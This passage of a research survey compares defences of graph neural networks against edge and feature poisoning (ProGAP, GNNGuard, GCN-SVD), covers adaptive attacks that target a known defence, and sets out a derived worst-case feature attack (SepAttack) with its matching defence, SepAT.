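One way to defend a GNN is to delete suspicious edges before the model uses the graph. GCN-Jaccard does this with a fixed rule about shared features, while newer methods learn what a false edge looks like. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, introduced ProGAP, which learns this on one graph and applies it to others:

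1. It runs a PGD attack on a large graph and trains a detector to tell the added edges from the original ones.
2. The detector gives each edge a score $d = \alpha t + (1-\alpha)s$. Here $t$ comes from a GCN that looks at both ends of the edge, $s$ is the similarity of their features, and $\alpha$ is learned.
3. On a new graph, ProGAP finds nodes that have few edges or differ from their neighbours, along with nodes connected mainly to these. It adds a learned vector, called a prompt, to their features.
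4. It deletes edges with low scores and trains a classifier on the rest. The detector stays fixed, and only the prompts and classifier change.

Xue and colleagues tested the ProGAP defence on four citation networks with three poisoning attacks. One of its three versions had the highest accuracy in 22 of the 24 tests. When Metattack changed 25% of Citeseer's edges, an undefended GCN's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 57.5%. Accuracy was 61.4% with GCN-Jaccard and 70.9% with a version of ProGAP trained on Pubmed.

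Removing edges between nodes with dissimilar features should work well against GF-Attack, which hardly uses features and so cannot avoid linking documents that have little in common. This defence would not restore an edge that GF-Attack had deleted.

### Down-weighting suspicious edges

A defence can also keep a suspicious edge but reduce its influence. At each layer, GNNGuard uses the similarity between two neighbouring nodes to estimate how relevant they are to each other. It gives dissimilar neighbours little weight and cuts the weakest edges. It also carries over part of the previous layer's weights, so that the graph does not change too abruptly between layers.

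Suppose a document has four real citations and one false one, and a layer averages the document's value with those of its neighbours. The false neighbour contributes one sixth of the result. If the defence cuts that neighbour's weight to a tenth of its original value, its share falls to about 2%.

GNNGuard should also help against InfMax as tested in InfMax's main experiments. Changing 28 features by 10 makes an altered document unlike all its unaltered neighbours, so GNNGuard would probably remove its links to them. GAIM's changes are smaller and might be harder to detect.

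GNNGuard was the best defence on the citation networks in the benchmark, where attackers changed at most five edges per target. But in the Citeseer test by Xue and colleagues, it left accuracy at 57.6%, almost the same as with no defence. A defence that protects single nodes from a few false edges may not work when an attacker changes a quarter of the graph.

### Low-rank approximation and GF-Attack

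The third approach is to split the adjacency matrix into components and keep only the largest:

$$A \approx \sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,p_i q_i^{\top},$$

where $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ are the singular values and $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the patterns that go with them. Entezari and colleagues proposed this defence, GCN-SVD, in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* (2020). According to Mafi and colleagues, they found that keeping ten components removed most of the damage from attacks like Nettack. A false edge between unrelated nodes does not fit the graph's broad structure, so it mainly affects the small components.

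GF-Attack targets the same part of the graph. Its loss, which it tries to enlarge, is the gap between $h(S')X$ and the rank-$T$ approximation $h(S')_TX$. If a defender applied a rank-$T$ approximation to the filter itself, the model would use only $h(S')_TX$ and discard exactly that gap.

Discarding the smallest components would not undo all the damage, because flipping an edge also changes the components that remain. For the path 1–2–3, a two-layer filter has eigenvalues 4, 1 and 0. Adding edge 1–3 changes them to 4, 1/4 and 1/4. A rank-2 defence discards the last component, which removes the rise from 0 to 1/4 that GF-Attack's loss measures, but it leaves the second eigenvalue at 1/4 instead of 1.

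GCN-SVD also differs from this ideal case because it approximates the adjacency matrix instead of the filter and ranks components by absolute size. It can therefore keep a strongly negative component that the approximation assumed in GF-Attack would drop. But it keeps only ten of more than 2,000 components in Cora, while GF-Attack's loss covers 128, so it should still remove most of what the attack targets. The two 2026 studies that tested low-rank defences used other attacks, so they did not test this.

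Several of GF-Attack's designers later used similar reasoning for defence. In *Not All Low-Pass Filters Are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021), Chang and colleagues proved that only components with eigenvalues in a certain interval are stable when edges change, and they built a defence that filters out the rest.

Low-rank approximation can defend well against attacks, but it also removes useful detail from the graph. When Metattack changed half of Pubmed's edges, GCN-SVD, which uses this defence, kept accuracy at 81.2%, compared with 65.6% for an undefended GCN. On the unaltered Citeseer graph, however, GCN-SVD lowered accuracy from 73.2% to 68.6%.

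### Attacks designed against a known defence

Most of these tests have the same weakness. The attacker plans the changes on an undefended model, and the defence then removes changes that were never meant to get past it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and includes it in the search. If $C$ is the cleaning step and $f$ the classifier, the attacker looks for the altered graph $\hat G$ that maximises

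$$\mathcal L\big(f(C(\hat G))\big)\quad\text{instead of}\quad \mathcal L\big(f(\hat G)\big).$$

The attacker would, for example, add only edges between documents that share enough words when facing GCN-Jaccard, and favour edges that affect the largest singular components when facing GCN-SVD.

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), Mujkanovic and colleagues tested established defences against attackers who knew about them. According to Mafi and colleagues, many widely cited defences lost most of their apparent robustness. Earlier studies had overrated them by testing against attackers without this knowledge.

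Xue and colleagues found much the same in 2026. The table gives accuracy under their adaptive evasion attack.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 59.0% | 45.4% | 64.8% |
| GCN-SVD | 56.8% | 45.7% | 65.8% |
| GNNGuard | 61.5% | 48.0% | 66.5% |
| GRAND | 51.7% | 47.1% | 27.8% |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 63.2% | 52.9% | 61.2% |
| ProGAP | 71.5% | 66.0% | 73.9% |

GCN-SVD and GNNGuard were within three points of the undefended model. ProGAP did much better, but its designers, Xue and colleagues, ran the test themselves. Their attack relies on gradients, and ProGAP deletes every edge below a threshold, a step that has no useful gradient unless the attacker replaces it with a smooth approximation. They do not explain how they handled this, so a better adaptive attack might do more damage.

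Ngo and colleagues excluded attacks tailored to each defence from their benchmark, so GNNGuard's low error rates there mainly show how well it works when the attacker doesn't expect it. The researchers did run an adaptive version of PR-BCD, but found only marginal differences from the ordinary version.

Another defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked graphs. Gosch and colleagues (2023) found that earlier tests of this method were biased because the model had already seen the unaltered test nodes during training.

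### The worst-case feature attack

Attacks that change features have a worst case that can be written down exactly, at least for a simplified model. Mafi and colleagues derived it in October 2026 for a GCN without ReLUs. They look for the feature change $\Delta X$ that shifts the model's output the most:

$$\max_{\Delta X}\ \big\|\hat A^{L}\,\Delta X\,W\big\|_2^2\quad\text{with}\quad\|\Delta X\|_F^2\le\gamma,$$

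where $W$ is the product of the weight matrices and $\gamma$ is the budget. In a connected graph, the solution is

$$\Delta X^* = \sqrt{\gamma}\;v\,w^{\top},\qquad v_i=\sqrt{\frac{\tilde d_i}{\sum_j\tilde d_j}}.$$

The vector $v$ contains the nodes' shares, and $w$ is the combination of features that the weights amplify most. Mafi and colleagues call this the separation principle.

The degrees appear because $v$ is the only pattern that the graph filter passes on at full strength. For the path 1–2–3, the degrees with self-loops are 2, 3 and 2, so $v\approx(0.53, 0.65, 0.53)$. Multiplying by $\hat A$ leaves $v$ unchanged at every layer, while the pattern $(1,0,-1)$ loses half its strength each time.

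The resulting attack, SepAttack, needs the model's weights but no gradients. Its targeted form beat Nettack in every test on Cora and Citeseer. With five feature flips at the target itself, it succeeded on 23.0% of Cora targets, compared with Nettack's 19.5%, and was about 70 times faster. Both attacks maximise the same kind of score, so SepAttack's lead may come from using the victim model's own weights instead of a surrogate's.

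The matching defence, SepAT, computes the worst-case change at every training step and penalises the model if its output moves when that change is added or subtracted. Under the strongest SepAttack tested, SepAT raised accuracy from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora and from 15.4% to 33.2% on Citeseer, but only from 40.6% to 42.6% on Pubmed. Mafi and colleagues did not test SepAT against adaptive attacks that use other directions, so its wider value is unknown.

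The undefended figure of 16.0% for Cora is also puzzling, because SepAttack with the same nominal budget left a GCN at 65.4% in another test. The tests used different training splits, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the gap. A difference in feature scaling might explain it.

### Feature attacks with less knowledge

InfMax also separates the choice of nodes, which depends on the graph, from the choice of features, which depends on expertise. The separation principle gives this division some theoretical support. Mafi and colleagues tested how much each choice matters by replacing one or both with random values. The table shows a GCN's accuracy.

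| Feature change | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 74.6% | 85.5% | 86.1% |
| Best node shares, random features | 82.6% | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.0% |
| Random node shares, best features | 81.1% | 72.2% | 74.3% | 75.0% |
| Both best | 65.4% | 62.1% | 28.1% | 42.4% |

An attacker who knew every node's degree but nothing about the features would do almost no damage. The third row makes the graph look more important than it is, because random shares can be positive or negative and partly cancel out. When Mafi and colleagues gave every node an equal share of the best feature change, the attack did only 3 to 10 points less damage than with the ideal shares. Knowing which features matter therefore helps an attacker much more than knowing the degrees.

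A surrogate model can sometimes supply this knowledge. On Cora-ML and Pubmed, changes computed on one GCN did 97% to 104% as much damage to four other kinds of GNN. On Cora and Citeseer, where each feature is 0 or 1, the figure was only 20% to 73%.

The worst case assumes the attacker can change every node by any fraction, which is impossible for words in a document. It also doesn't determine which 27 documents an InfMax attacker should pick. For an attacker who controls only some nodes, Mafi and colleagues suggest dividing the change among them by the same square-root rule. With 100 random nodes, this did more damage than dividing it equally, but they don't claim it is the best possible choice.
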